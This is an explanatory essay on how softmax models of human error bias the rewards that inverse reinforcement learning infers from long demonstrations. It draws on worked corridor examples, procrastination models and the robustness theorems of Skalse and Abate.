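A contractor who abandons a task because another one pays better may have judged her chances correctly and chosen the option that earned her the most money. A softmax model can represent this by including quitting as an action with its own value. But if the modeller attributes every unfinished task to random errors, the estimated error rate will be too high.

Suppose contractors give up almost immediately on 44% of the tasks that take longer than an hour. On the other 56% they never quit, but they make errors at a constant rate that halves their chance of success every 9 hours. Their overall success rate would be 50% at 1.5 hours and 22% at 12 hours, the same as on the Weibull curve. Someone who looked only at the 1.5-hour tasks and attributed every failure to errors would estimate an error rate six times too high.

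Nobody knows whether contractors gave up that often, but METR's payment scheme encouraged people to quit early. The example applies only to longer tasks, since people succeeded on far more than 56% of the shortest ones. Still, it shows that early quitting could explain a slow fall in success even if the risk of error never changed.

Quitting can also make success rates fall faster on long tasks, because people are more likely to get bored or interrupted the longer they work.

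Leaving out everyone who quit wouldn't solve the problem. People often give up because they're stuck, so those who carry on probably found the task easier. Their success rate would overstate how well the quitters would have done if they had continued. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating, so researchers could use the recordings to work out when and why people stopped. A better experiment would pay people the same whether they finished quickly or slowly, and give them no better-paid work to move on to.

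### Adding steps to the same task

A more direct test is to vary the number of steps while keeping the type of step the same. Psychologists have run similar experiments on several tasks, including mental arithmetic, remembering lists and following instructions. Most had other aims, but they provide some evidence about how errors build up.

In mental arithmetic, a person has to remember earlier results while working out later ones. To add 138 and 326, she might add 8 and 6, then keep the 4 from 14 in mind while she adds the tens and the hundreds. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) describes work from 1978 by the psychologist Graham Hitch, who fitted a mathematical model to people's errors in such sums. He concluded that the chance of forgetting a result rises exponentially with the number of calculations done since.

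Forgetting of this kind can make success fall faster than exponentially. Suppose that each new calculation gives her a 2% chance of forgetting each digit she is holding in memory. In a sum with n digits, she has to remember the first digit through n − 1 later calculations, the second through n − 2, and so on. That gives her n(n − 1)/2 chances to forget a digit. She remembers every digit 94% of the time in a three-digit sum, 40% in a ten-digit sum and 2% in a 20-digit sum. If her success rate fell exponentially, 40% at ten digits would mean 16% at 20.

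The 2% is illustrative, and the effect mostly disappears if she can write the digits down. Crichton and colleagues make a similar point about physical tasks. Someone following a recipe can look at the ingredients on the counter instead of remembering what she has done. A laboratory technician with a written procedure and labelled flasks can do much the same, so her hazard rate need not rise for this reason.

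Fatigue can produce a similar curve. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) is a theoretical study of workers who have to start again from the beginning after any error. It cites evidence that people's performance in some repetitive tasks declines exponentially with time. If the chance of getting a step right starts at p and is multiplied by a constant r at each new step, the chance of completing n steps is

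P(finish) = pⁿ × r^(n(n − 1)/2)

which has the same n(n − 1)/2 as the forgotten digits. When r is below 1, success falls faster than exponentially.

*Auditory Short-Term Memory Behaves Like Visual Short-Term Memory* reports that people also recognise a single sound or visual pattern from a list less accurately when the list is longer. They answered only one question per list, so the decline can't come from multiplying many chances of error. A model that estimated the error rate on short lists and held it fixed would therefore underestimate errors on long ones.

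Crichton and colleagues ran a memory experiment that gives some idea of how much people differ. They showed 15 people ten pairs of names and digits, such as x = 4, for two seconds each. On average, people recalled 6.5 digits when the names were single letters and 7.2 when they were ordinary nouns. If everyone had the same independent chance of forgetting each pair, the number recalled would have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The actual standard deviation was 3.7 for letters and 3.4 for nouns. Five of the 15 people averaged nine or more with both kinds of name. Unless those five broke the rules by taking notes, which was possible because they took part online, some people were much better at the task than others. A single error rate for the whole group would badly underestimate how many people could remember a long list.

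The steps in a chain also differ in difficulty, even when they look alike. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, asked 21 students to add lists of four to six single-digit numbers in their heads. Lists were easier when some additions reached a round number, as in 15 + 5. When the students could see two numbers at once, they chose the order that made the additions easier. People can therefore reduce their risk of error by rearranging a task, which a model with a fixed error rate per step leaves out. But the lists with more round numbers were also shorter, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

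A single difficult step can matter more than the number of steps. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, 300 people worked through the same chain of additions, and only 70 gave the correct total of 4,100. Of the 230 who got it wrong, 184 answered 5,000. Random errors at different steps would have produced many different wrong answers. People with better short-term memories did no better, so the problem doesn't seem to have been forgetting. Most people evidently made the same mistake at the same step, and a longer chain without that step might well be easier.

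Campbell and Charness, whose work Crichton and colleagues also describe, had people memorise an eight-step method for squaring two-digit numbers. To square 23, for example, a person multiplies 26 by 20 and adds 9. Most errors occurred at five of the eight steps. That is weak evidence that some steps are riskier than others, since any five steps would account for 62.5% of the errors if all eight were equally risky. The type of error is more informative, because people who made mistakes had mostly calculated correctly but used one intermediate result in place of another. Such mistakes depend on which numbers a person is holding in mind, so their likelihood can change from step to step even when the calculations are equally easy.

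The experiment closest to the corridor used children. In *Following instructions from working memory*, 60 children with an average age of nearly nine followed instructions such as touching a red ruler and then picking up a yellow folder. The researchers began with one action and added another after every six attempts, up to six actions. They kept the wording equally simple, so that only the length changed. But they stopped testing a child after three incorrect attempts at one length, so only the children who did well on short sequences attempted the long ones. This is a sensible way to find the longest sequence a child can manage, but it makes the results a poor measure of how success falls with length.

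A better test would give everyone tasks of every length, whether or not they had failed a shorter one. Suppose people complete a ten-step procedure without error 82% of the time. If their risk is constant, they should complete 20 steps 67% of the time and 40 steps 45% of the time. If errors build up as they do for the forgotten digits, the success rates should be 43% and 3%. Even a fairly small experiment could distinguish these predictions, provided the steps were equally hard and each person repeated the task at every length with fresh materials. The researchers would also have to record quitting separately from errors.

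## How does the assumption bias rewards inferred from a long demonstration?

An observer who infers a person's reward from a demonstration looks for rewards that make her actions likely under the softmax model. If the model predicts that people who care only a little almost never finish a long task, he will conclude that someone who finishes it cares a lot. This reasoning is sound if her errors are independent from step to step. Otherwise, he will usually overestimate how much she cares or how careful she is, and the overestimate grows with the length of the task.

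### A flawless run

In the corridor with four actions at each step, any wrong action ends the task with nothing. At first, the observer thinks βR is equally likely to be 3, 5, 7 or 9, so his average estimate is 6. He then watches a person walk the whole corridor without an error. Under optimal values, the likelihood of this record for each value of βR is pⁿ. His posterior belief in each value is its likelihood divided by the sum of the four likelihoods.

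| βR | Chance of 5 flawless steps | Belief afterwards | Chance of 100 flawless steps | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 15% | 0.00009% | 0.00005% |
| 5 | 90% | 27% | 14% | 7% |
| 7 | 99% | 29% | 76% | 41% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 29% | 96% | 52% |

His average estimate rises to 6.5 after the 5-step run and to 7.9 after the 100-step run. The short run rules out almost nothing, while the long one rules out 3 and makes 5 unlikely. Neither run distinguishes 7 from 9 well, because success is likely under both. The exact averages therefore depend on the highest values his prior includes. If he had also allowed values of 11 and 13, his estimate would have started at 8 and reached 10.0 after the long run.

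The estimate of 7.9 is correct if the person's noise is independent at every step. She then had a hundred separate chances to ruin the task and avoided them all, which is much stronger evidence of a high reward than avoiding five.

Suppose instead that she chose one of four complete plans at the start, with the same βR, and carried it out without error. Her hundred correct steps then come from one good choice, so the observer should raise his estimate only from 6 to 6.1. The standard model overshoots that by 1.8. If she made ten choices, each covering ten steps, the right estimate would be 6.8. The record looks the same in all three cases, so the observer can't tell from one flawless run how many choices she made.

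### Does she care more, or is she just careful?

An observer can infer only the product of β and R from the corridor. If he fixes β at 1, he will attribute the whole excess to the reward and conclude that the prize is worth 7.9 to her instead of 6.1. If he fixes the reward at 1, he will conclude that β is 7.9 and expect her to be more reliable elsewhere than she is.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a person follows a softmax on soft values, assuming the wrong β rescales every inferred reward by the same factor. This is fairly harmless because it doesn't change which goal the person appears to prefer.

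The error from compounding is worse, because its size depends on the length of the task. Suppose a person values two prizes equally. One is at the end of a 10-step corridor and the other at the end of a 100-step corridor. She has practised both routes until they are routine, and she finishes each one 82% of the time. If the observer sees a share s of her attempts succeed, the per-step model with optimal values gives

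βR ≈ ln((k − 1) n / ln(1/s))

With k = 4, the estimates are 5.0 for the short corridor and 7.3 for the long one. If he uses a single β for both tasks, he'll conclude that she values the second prize 46% more than the first. Each further tenfold increase in length would add 2.3 to the estimate, even if what she wants and how often she succeeds stayed the same. Under self-consistent values, the two estimates are about 5.4 and 8.0, so the effect is much the same.

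This is probably the most harmful form of the bias, since people usually infer rewards in order to compare goals. A machine that relied on these estimates would get her the second prize instead of the first whenever it couldn't get her both.

### Failing, quitting and never starting

People also reveal something about what they want when they don't finish a task. The next table shows the observer's average estimate of βR after three records of a 100-step corridor, starting each time from the same prior with an average of 6. The first column of estimates is correct for someone who makes a single choice among four plans. In the last row, the person turns down the task for something else worth 4 (in the same units as βR), also choosing by softmax.

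| What the observer sees | One choice of plan | Optimal values | Self-consistent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finishes | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| She fails, at an unknown step | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| She never starts | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

If she really makes one choice, both per-step models overestimate her reward whether she succeeds or fails. They predict that most people will fail at such a long task, so a success raises the estimate too much and a failure lowers it too little. Self-consistent values make both errors larger. With those values, someone with a βR of 7 would almost never finish 100 steps, so a single success makes the observer virtually certain that βR is 9, the highest value he considered.

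The inferred reward can be even stranger when we know at which step she failed. Suppose she makes her mistake at step 50. Under optimal values, the 49 correct steps count in her favour and the mistake counts against her, giving an estimate of 5.6. Under self-consistent values, the estimate is 9.0, the same as if she had finished. A person who cared less would have expected to fail from the start and acted almost at random, so she would almost certainly have failed before step 50. Under self-consistent values, a late failure is therefore strong evidence that she cares.

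Quitting can instead bias the estimate downward. Suppose that βR is 9 and one of the three wrong actions is to leave for another job worth 6. Under optimal values, she leaves on about 4.7% of steps. An observer who doesn't know about the job and counts each departure as a worthless mistake will infer a βR of about 4.1. METR's contractors could often earn more by moving on to another task, so they would also look unmotivated to such an observer.

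Even if he knows about the other job, his inference depends on how he thinks she values her later steps. Suppose she quits with 60 steps left, for a job worth 4. If he assumes optimal values, continuing is worth the full prize, so he infers that βR is probably below 4. If he assumes self-consistent values, someone with a βR of 7 has only about an even chance of finishing from there, so continuing is worth roughly half the prize, and he can conclude only that βR is probably below about 7. The bound of 4 is too low if she rightly expected to make mistakes, but if she would have finished reliably, the bound of 7 is too high.

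Neither version explains quitting near the end well. In the corridor, the value of continuing never falls as the person gets closer to the prize, so under both models, stopping at step 90 can only be an error. But she may have discovered that the task was harder than she thought, a possibility neither model includes.

The same choice of values affects what he infers when she never starts. If he uses optimal values, he infers that she doesn't want the prize, when she may want it and expect to fail. If he uses self-consistent values, he attributes her inaction to an expectation of failure, even if she would have succeeded and didn't care about the prize. Psychologists have suggested other reasons why people avoid tasks they want to complete. The simulated perfectionists in *a process model of procrastination* do no work when time pressure or the cost of effort is high. In *A Computational Model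 of Self-Signaling in Procrastination*, people avoid work partly because slow progress might show them that they aren't very competent. A softmax observer who leaves out these costs will subtract them from the reward he infers.

### A slower route every day

Laidlaw and Dragan used their commuter example to show that softmax fails to predict habits when the observer already knows the commuter's reward function. An observer who doesn't know the reward function and infers it using softmax will mistake her habit for a preference.

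Suppose she chooses each day between a slow route and a fast one. The observer thinks there's a 99% chance that she cares only about time, which makes the fast route better by βΔ = 2, and a 1% chance that she likes the slow route enough to make it better by the same amount. Under softmax, she takes the slow route 12% of the time if she cares only about time and 88% of the time if she likes the slow route. Each day she takes the slow route therefore multiplies the observer's odds that she likes it by e², or about 7.4.

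After one day, he thinks there's a 7% chance that she likes the slow route. After two days it is 36%, after three 80% and after four 97%. By the end of a month he is virtually certain.

But she may have picked the slow route once, on her first day, and followed it ever since without thinking. Only the first day is then evidence about what she likes, so his belief should stay at 7% however long he watches, but he has counted that one choice twenty times. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest several reasons why people repeat themselves like this, including muscle memory, consistent biases and limits on how much they can compute.

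Repetition still provides some evidence. If she passed a sign each morning advertising the faster route and ignored it, she would be making something closer to a new choice every day. Her repeated choices should count as somewhere between one choice and twenty, but the softmax model always counts them as twenty.

### Ninety-nine days of boring work

In the corridor example, the observer knows what the prize is. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. An observer who understands her goal could be right every time, but even a small error in that understanding could lower their accuracy below 99%. A learning system trained only to predict actions may then select the wrong explanation.

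Per-step noise is a flaw of this kind. Suppose the enjoyment explanation gives her a 99% chance of doing the boring task each day. It then assigns the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 1 in 270, and the last day lowers that probability the most. A model with the correct goal and a 5% chance of error each day assigns the record a probability of 1 in 169, so it fits slightly better. With a 6% chance of error, the probability falls to 1 in 487 and the model fits worse. Although she made no errors, a model with the correct goal fits her behaviour worse than one with the wrong motive if its daily error rate is above about 5.4%.

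The wrong explanation also leads to bad predictions when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, an observer who thinks she enjoys the work will expect her to keep doing it.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains much more detail than this. A student revising for an exam chooses topics and practice questions that make sense only if she has an exam to pass, so an observer who knows about the exam should predict her behaviour much better. They accept that this is reasonable but point out that similar expectations have been wrong before. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees. This example concerns language rather than motives, so it shows only that the better explanation can predict less well,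 not that it usually does.

Incomplete records make the problem worse. Steinhardt and Evans note that an internet company might have a record of someone reading course notes nearly every day, but not of her taking the final exam or getting a job because of her grade. If the record stops after 99 days, it leaves out day 100, the only day the enjoyment explanation predicts wrongly. The record then has a probability of 37% under that explanation, compared with 0.6% under the correct goal with 5% errors.

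### Why Alice seems not to care

Steinhardt and Evans also simulate an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or waits. Working carries a penalty of 1 and earns her a reward R, which falls slightly with every day of delay. She waits for eight days and does the work on the last.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans and three co-authors, gives the details of the simulation. The observer considers eight possible rewards, from 0.5 to 8, and five values of β, from 0.1 to 1,000. Each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. The observer compares two models of Alice. The first treats her as a softmax planner with self-consistent values. The second also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd.

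After six days, the softmax observer is very confident that Alice doesn't care about the task, meaning that R is too small to make the work worthwhile. With two days left, he gives her a 0.5% chance of doing the task at the last minute. The observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting gives her about a 20% chance.

The first observer starts by giving a probability of only 8.75% to R being 0.5 and β being at least 10, but a person with those values would wait nearly every time. If Alice wants the reward and plans well, she should do the work soon, because delay only makes her worse off. If she wants it and is extremely noisy, she has roughly an even chance of waiting each day, so the chance of eight waits in a row is less than 1 in 250. By day eight, the best explanation available to him by far is that she doesn't care about the reward.

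Then she does the work. Someone with a high β who didn't want the reward would almost never do that, so the explanation he favoured becomes very unlikely. Someone with a high β who did want it would have worked on the first day. The remaining explanation is that Alice is very noisy and happened to wait eight times before working. A very noisy person's actions are weak evidence of what she wants, so his estimate of R returns to roughly where it was before he saw anything, even though she completed a task she cares about.

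Hyperbolic discounting explains the same record without much noise. With k = 2 and R = 4, working at once on the first day is worth 4/3 − 1, or 0.33, because the reward arrives a day after the work. Working tomorrow is worth 3.9/5 − 1/3, or 0.45, so she plans to do it tomorrow. The next day the comparison is nearly the same, so she puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't postpone it any longer, and working is worth slightly more than nothing, so she works. An observer who considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care, and he infers a high reward when she finishes.

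An earlier paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), shows that this kind of model can even infer that a person prefers the option she chose less often. A simulated person eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and attributes the café meal to noise. The model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

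Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain walks like hers. When a person headed towards the café but stopped for a doughnut, participants gave the highest rating to the explanation that she had given in to temptation. They had already seen her choose the café twice, which made that explanation easier to reach. Their answers show that people find the inference natural, but not that it is correct.

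Hyperbolic discounting is only one of several reasons people delay. In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) studied the records of 173 psychology students at one university who had to take part in at least seven hours of experiments during a 16-week semester. Some finished early, while others left nearly everything to the end. In the paper's simulations, students with the same reward finished as early as they could if they didn't discount it, and waited until the end if they discounted it by 10% a week. The simulated students who waited had preferences that were consistent over time, and their choices weren't unusually noisy. Other simulated students waited for experiments that interested them, as some of the real students said they did.

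A third mechanism, in which students discount future effort more steeply than future rewards, produced repeated delays only when the reward was fairly small, so delay can be some evidence of a low reward. Chebolu and Dayan compared only the general shape of the simulations and the records, so it isn't clear how many students delayed for each reason.

### Compounding, discounting and length

In Alice's case, unlike the corridor, the observer's main mistake is about how she discounts. He would make it even if each day's choice were independent of the last. Treating eight days of waiting as eight separate decisions makes him much more confident in the mistake.

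In the corridor, by contrast, compounding biases the inferred rewards even without discounting, because the model counts more independent choices than the person made.

Wrong assumptions about discounting can bias the estimate even if she does make a fresh choice at every step. Suppose she doesn't discount and finishes a 100-step corridor half of the time, so her βR is 6.1. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.99 expects her to be careless at the start, when the prize is far away. To explain her success, he has to infer a βR of about 12. If he ignores discounting in a person who does discount at that rate, he will infer about half the true value. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that very mild errors of this sort can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

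Even when every assumption is correct, a longer flawless run should raise the estimate, as it did from 6.5 to 7.9, so that increase isn't a bias. But length also magnifies small errors in the assumptions. If a wrong explanation makes each step just 5% more likely than the right one does, it makes a run of a hundred steps about 130 times as likely.

A researcher could separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. If she adds steps to a task without making it take longer, and the inferred reward rises while the person succeeds just as often, the likely cause is compounding. If the inferred reward changes only when she adds a delay without adding steps, the model probably has the wrong discounting. If recording more days of the same routine keeps making the observer more certain, the observer is probably counting each repetition of a habit as new evidence.

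### Would more varied data fix it?

One objection is that a sensible observer wouldn't rely on one long record. He could watch the same person do many different things and estimate β along with her rewards instead of guessing it.

More of the same data doesn't help. If the person with two equal prizes walks each corridor a thousand times, the observer's estimates will settle more firmly on 5.0 and 7.3. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about people whose behaviour fits a slightly different reward from their true one: "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

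Estimating β jointly helps only if some of the data determine it. If the observer knows that the first prize is worth 1 to her, he can work out from the short corridor that β is 5. But if he applies that β to the long corridor, he will still infer that the second prize is worth 1.46. Letting β differ between the two tasks removes the contradiction, but then he can't learn anything about the second prize's value from the long corridor, because a higher β and a higher reward explain her success equally well.

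He needs a choice that doesn't involve the corridors. If he offers her the two prizes directly and she takes each about half of the time, he learns that she values them equally and can conclude that her β is effectively 7.3 in the long corridor and 5 in the short one. With enough such comparisons, he could estimate how β changes with length and correct for it in other tasks. This would work quite well for prizes that he can hand over, such as money. It would be much harder for goals that people pursue over years, because nobody can offer a finished career as an alternative to a finished novel.

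Some methods already let β vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that a single β assumes people paid the same kind of attention in every demonstration. It gives each feature of the task its own β, with a low value for any feature the person seems to have neglected at first, and then asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes β for people's comparisons of a language model's answers, so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. Reducing β for long chains would similarly stop them from dominating the estimate. But it would also change the predicted error rate at each step, and it wouldn't address the actual problem, which is that the steps aren't independent.

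Watching the person in varied environments can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that if actions have sufficiently different consequences in different environments, a reward learned in them will carry over to new ones, even if the observer can't identify it completely. For example, if the person who did 99 days of boring work takes a shortcut to the goal in an environment that has one, the observer can stop believing that she enjoyed the work. But guarantees like this assume that the observer has the right model of how she chooses. If the model is wrong, a new environment is useful mainly because the model may visibly fail there, and the observer has to be willing to replace it when it does.

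An observer who drops the assumption also has to know what to replace it with. Adding hyperbolic discounting corrected the inference about Alice because the simulation allowed for discounting in advance. If she had waited because she feared doing badly, an observer who considered only noise and discounting would have attributed her delay to one of them, and might have got the reward wrong again. Steinhardt and Evans add that most of the data companies hold consists of short snapshots of many people. An observer can't tell from such data whether two people who act differently have different plans or have reached different stages of the same plan.

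Steinhardt and Evans think some mistakes would remain even if the data covered an unlimited variety of situations. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he thinks he would always start again. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts what he does in a very wide range of situations. It may still be wrong about what he values, and no further record of his smoking would reveal the mistake. One possible solution they mention is to give more weight to choices people make after long thought, advice or a trial period, but they say it remains difficult to turn this into a practical and safe algorithm.

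## How wrong can the human model be before the inferred reward is wrong?

An observer who gets only β wrong can still infer a reward that ranks every policy correctly, as long as the person's true β is the same everywhere. Few other mistakes are this harmless. In the worst case, even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a reward as far from the true one as a reward that ranks all policies equally, though the examples that prove this are rather contrived.

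### Which mistakes are harmless?

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proposed a precise definition of robustness. A person has a true reward R* and chooses according to some behavioural model g. The observer sees the resulting behaviour, g(R*), but believes that she follows a different model, f. He looks for a reward R that would produce the same behaviour under his own model:

f(R) = g(R*)

His model is *robust* to the mistake if, for every R*, every R that solves this equation is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f would lead to an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that f can produce any behaviour g can.

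Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker standard, R and R* have the same optimal policies, so a machine that perfectly optimised R would do what is best for the person. Under the stronger standard, R and R* rank all policies in the same order, including policies that choose at random. The stronger standard matters when a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to pick among the others.

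Suppose a person chooses between options A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 1 to her, and the observer assumes a softmax with β = 1. If her β is actually 2, he infers values of 6, 4 and 2, up to an added constant. This does no harm, because A is still the best option and B is still as good as a coin flip between A and C. Suppose instead that she picks A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, because she errs at a fixed rate, however bad the error. He correctly infers that A is best, but he wrongly infers that B and C are equally good and that the coin flip is better than B.

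The table gives the exact conditions that Skalse and Abate prove for three common models.

| Observer's model | Finds the right optimal policies if the person | Ranks all policies correctly if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax on optimal values | takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | follows the same model with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple condition) | follows the same model with any level of noise |
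| Optimality | follows the same model exactly | has only one choice to make, between two actions |

The model that assumes people take only optimal actions does worst. If a person usually picks A but picks B 10% of the time, an observer using this model concludes that A and B are equally good. If she always picks A, the observer can't tell whether B is better than C, even though the model is correct.

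Maximum causal entropy uses soft values, which are higher when there are more options. Suppose one road leads to a single destination worth 0.5, and another leads to a junction with four destinations worth 1 each. A driver who follows a softmax on optimal values with β = 1 takes the second road 62% of the time. An observer who assumes soft values would expect her to take it more often, so he concludes that the single destination is the best of the five, by 0.89.

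Someone who expects to make mistakes can violate the condition for softmax on optimal values. Suppose she chooses between a prize at the end of a 10-step corridor, with βR = 5, and a certain payment worth 4 in the same units. Under self-consistent values, she knows she has only a 68% chance of finishing, so she values the corridor at 3.4 and takes the payment 65% of the time. An observer who assumes optimal values infers that she prefers the payment to the prize. A machine that acts on this inference would take the payment for her, even if it makes no mistakes and could have fetched the prize.

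### How large can the error be?

Skalse and Abate also proved in 2023 that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even by the weaker standard. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. A year later, they showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this is not guaranteed.

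The later paper measures the error with the *STARC distance*, which runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. The calculation removes any differences between the rewards that never affect how they rank policies, scales both rewards to length 1, and halves the straight-line distance between them. For the person who picks A 80% of the time, the inferred reward is 0.26 from the true one. A machine that optimises the wrong reward loses at most an amount proportional to this distance.

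If the observer's discount factor differs from the person's at all, the error in the inferred reward can reach 0.5, the distance between any reward and complete indifference. By the paper's formula, rewards 0.5 apart are at an angle of 60 degrees. The paper describes them as nearly perpendicular, but nearly perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart.

The proof relies on rewards that cancel out. If a person's discount factor is 0.98, a bonus of 980 now followed by a penalty of 1,000 at the next step is worth nothing to her, so adding the pair to her rewards wouldn't change her behaviour. An observer who assumes 0.99 therefore infers the same reward with or without the pair. But at his discount factor the pair is worth −10, which could outweigh everything else she cares about, so he can't be right in both cases. If the two discount factors are closer together, a larger bonus and penalty have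 the same effect.

A wrong belief about chance causes the same problem. A bet that wins 1,000 on heads and loses 1,000 on tails has an expected value of 0 if the coin is fair, but 20 if the coin lands heads 51% of the time.

Another theorem covers small changes in behaviour from any cause. Under softmax or maximum causal entropy, two people can behave almost identically and have opposite preferences. For example, one might slightly prefer A and pick it over B 50.1% of the time, while the other slightly prefers B and picks A 49.9% of the time. Considering only rewards of a fixed size doesn't rule this out, because bonuses and penalties that cancel can make up most of that size.

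These results describe the worst case over all possible reward functions, including ones in which huge bonuses and penalties cancel out. Few people have rewards like that. Skalse and Abate point out that if only a single event earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The corridor is such a task. Assuming the wrong discount factor there can double the estimate of βR, but moving forward is still the best action.

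*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also describes experiments by Chan and colleagues in which false models of people caused large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. Ordinary cases may therefore be much less fragile than the worst ones. The theorems are a good reason not to assume that a roughly correct model will give a roughly correct reward, but they don't show how often such a model fails to give one.

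### Rescaling a reward and distorting it

None of these theorems mentions the length of a task, so applying them to compounding is an inference.

Under softmax, a wrong but constant β only rescales the inferred reward, and Skalse and Abate argue that most reasonable models should share this property. Suppose that a person's behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, but that multiplying the whole reward by a positive number never changes what she does. Any reward could then be shrunk almost to zero without affecting her behaviour, so she would always behave as if she wanted nothing. A useful model therefore has to let the size of the reward affect behaviour, which means that we can mistake a more careful person for one who wants the same things more strongly.

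Compounding, by contrast, distorts the inferred preferences. The person in the earlier example values two prizes equally and finishes both corridors equally often, but her estimated βR is 5.0 for the 10-step corridor and 7.3 for the 100-step one. Either estimate alone is a harmless rescaling, but together they wrongly imply that she values the prizes differently. The theorem allows β to depend on what the person wants but requires it to be the same in every state. An effective β that rises with the length of the task breaks that condition.

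Watching her choose between the corridors would fix part of the problem. If the record includes a junction where she enters each corridor half of the time, the observer has to conclude that the two prizes are equally good. But if he allows for rewards other than the prizes, he can still explain her extra care in the long corridor by supposing that she loses 2.3 if she fails there. He then gets the best action right in every state, but he is wrong about risk. A 50% chance of finishing the long corridor is worth 2.5 to her, and he thinks it is worth 1.35. A machine that relied on his estimate would choose a guaranteed payment of 2 over that chance.

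The same distortion can arise within one corridor if the observer pools records from many people. In the group with an average error rate of 2%, careless people failed early, so those who had completed 90 steps made errors only 0.2% of the time. If the observer treats the group as one person with four actions at each step, he will infer an action gap that grows from 5.0 to 7.3 along the corridor. He will conclude that people mind late mistakes more than early ones, when the people who remain are simply more careful.

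### What do a few demonstrations leave out?

The theorems from 2023 assume unlimited data, so the observer knows how often the person takes each action in every state. One flawless run through a corridor shows only one action in each state the person passes through. It doesn't show how often the person would take each of the three wrong actions, so the observer can't tell which one the person thinks is worst. It also doesn't show what the person would do elsewhere, such as at a junction before the corridor.

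Even if the model of the human is correct, a small sample only approximates the human's behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* treats this error as another small change in behaviour, so the same worst case applies.

With so little data, his conclusions depend heavily on how many separate choices he thinks she made. With unlimited records, he could count her errors in each state without assuming anything about how one error relates to the next.

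### Fitting β instead of assuming it

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that measuring β can make a large difference, though it might seem pointless if a wrong β only rescales the reward.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people crossing a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal, while an observer tried to infer how much they liked each of four colours. The observer first watched them pursue four known rewards, five times each, and chose the β that best explained their behaviour. The observer then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues compared this method with assuming that β = 1. They measured *regret*, which is 0 if a machine that optimises the inferred reward does as well as one that optimises the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than acting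 at random.

When the simulated people followed a softmax, fitting β worked about as well as knowing it. Assuming β = 1 worked much worse for people who were noisier than β = 1 implies. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because an observer that overestimated β treated people's mistakes as strong evidence of what they wanted.

This is consistent with the theorem because the observer had only a few demonstrations and considered only rewards of a fixed overall size, so he couldn't make up for a wrong β by rescaling. Suppose there are two colours, and the squares of their values must add up to 1. A person who values red at 0.8 and blue at 0.6 picks red 88% of the time if her β is 10. An observer who assumes that β = 1 needs a gap of 2 between the values to explain this, but the largest gap he can choose is 1.4. His best guess is 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue, so he wrongly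 concludes that she dislikes blue. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accordingly treats rescaling as harmless only when the rescaled reward is among those the observer considers.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Short-sighted people planned with too low a discount factor. People with an "extremal" bias gave too much weight to the most intense moments of a route. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it. Fitting β reduced regret for short-sightedness and the extremal bias. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for an observer who knew exactly how they were biased. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

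For short-sighted people, assuming that β = 0.5 brought much of the same benefit as fitting β. Fitting therefore probably helps mainly by making the observer less confident, not because a lower β describes short-sightedness well.

Fitting β didn't help with optimism or pessimism. When these were extreme, softmax couldn't closely reproduce the person's behaviour with any of the rewards Ghosal and colleagues tried. The best β also varied widely between rewards, so a value fitted on known rewards was a poor guide to unknown ones. When people were extremely short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.1, softmax matched their behaviour closely and the best β was stable, but almost every reward fitted equally well. A close fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

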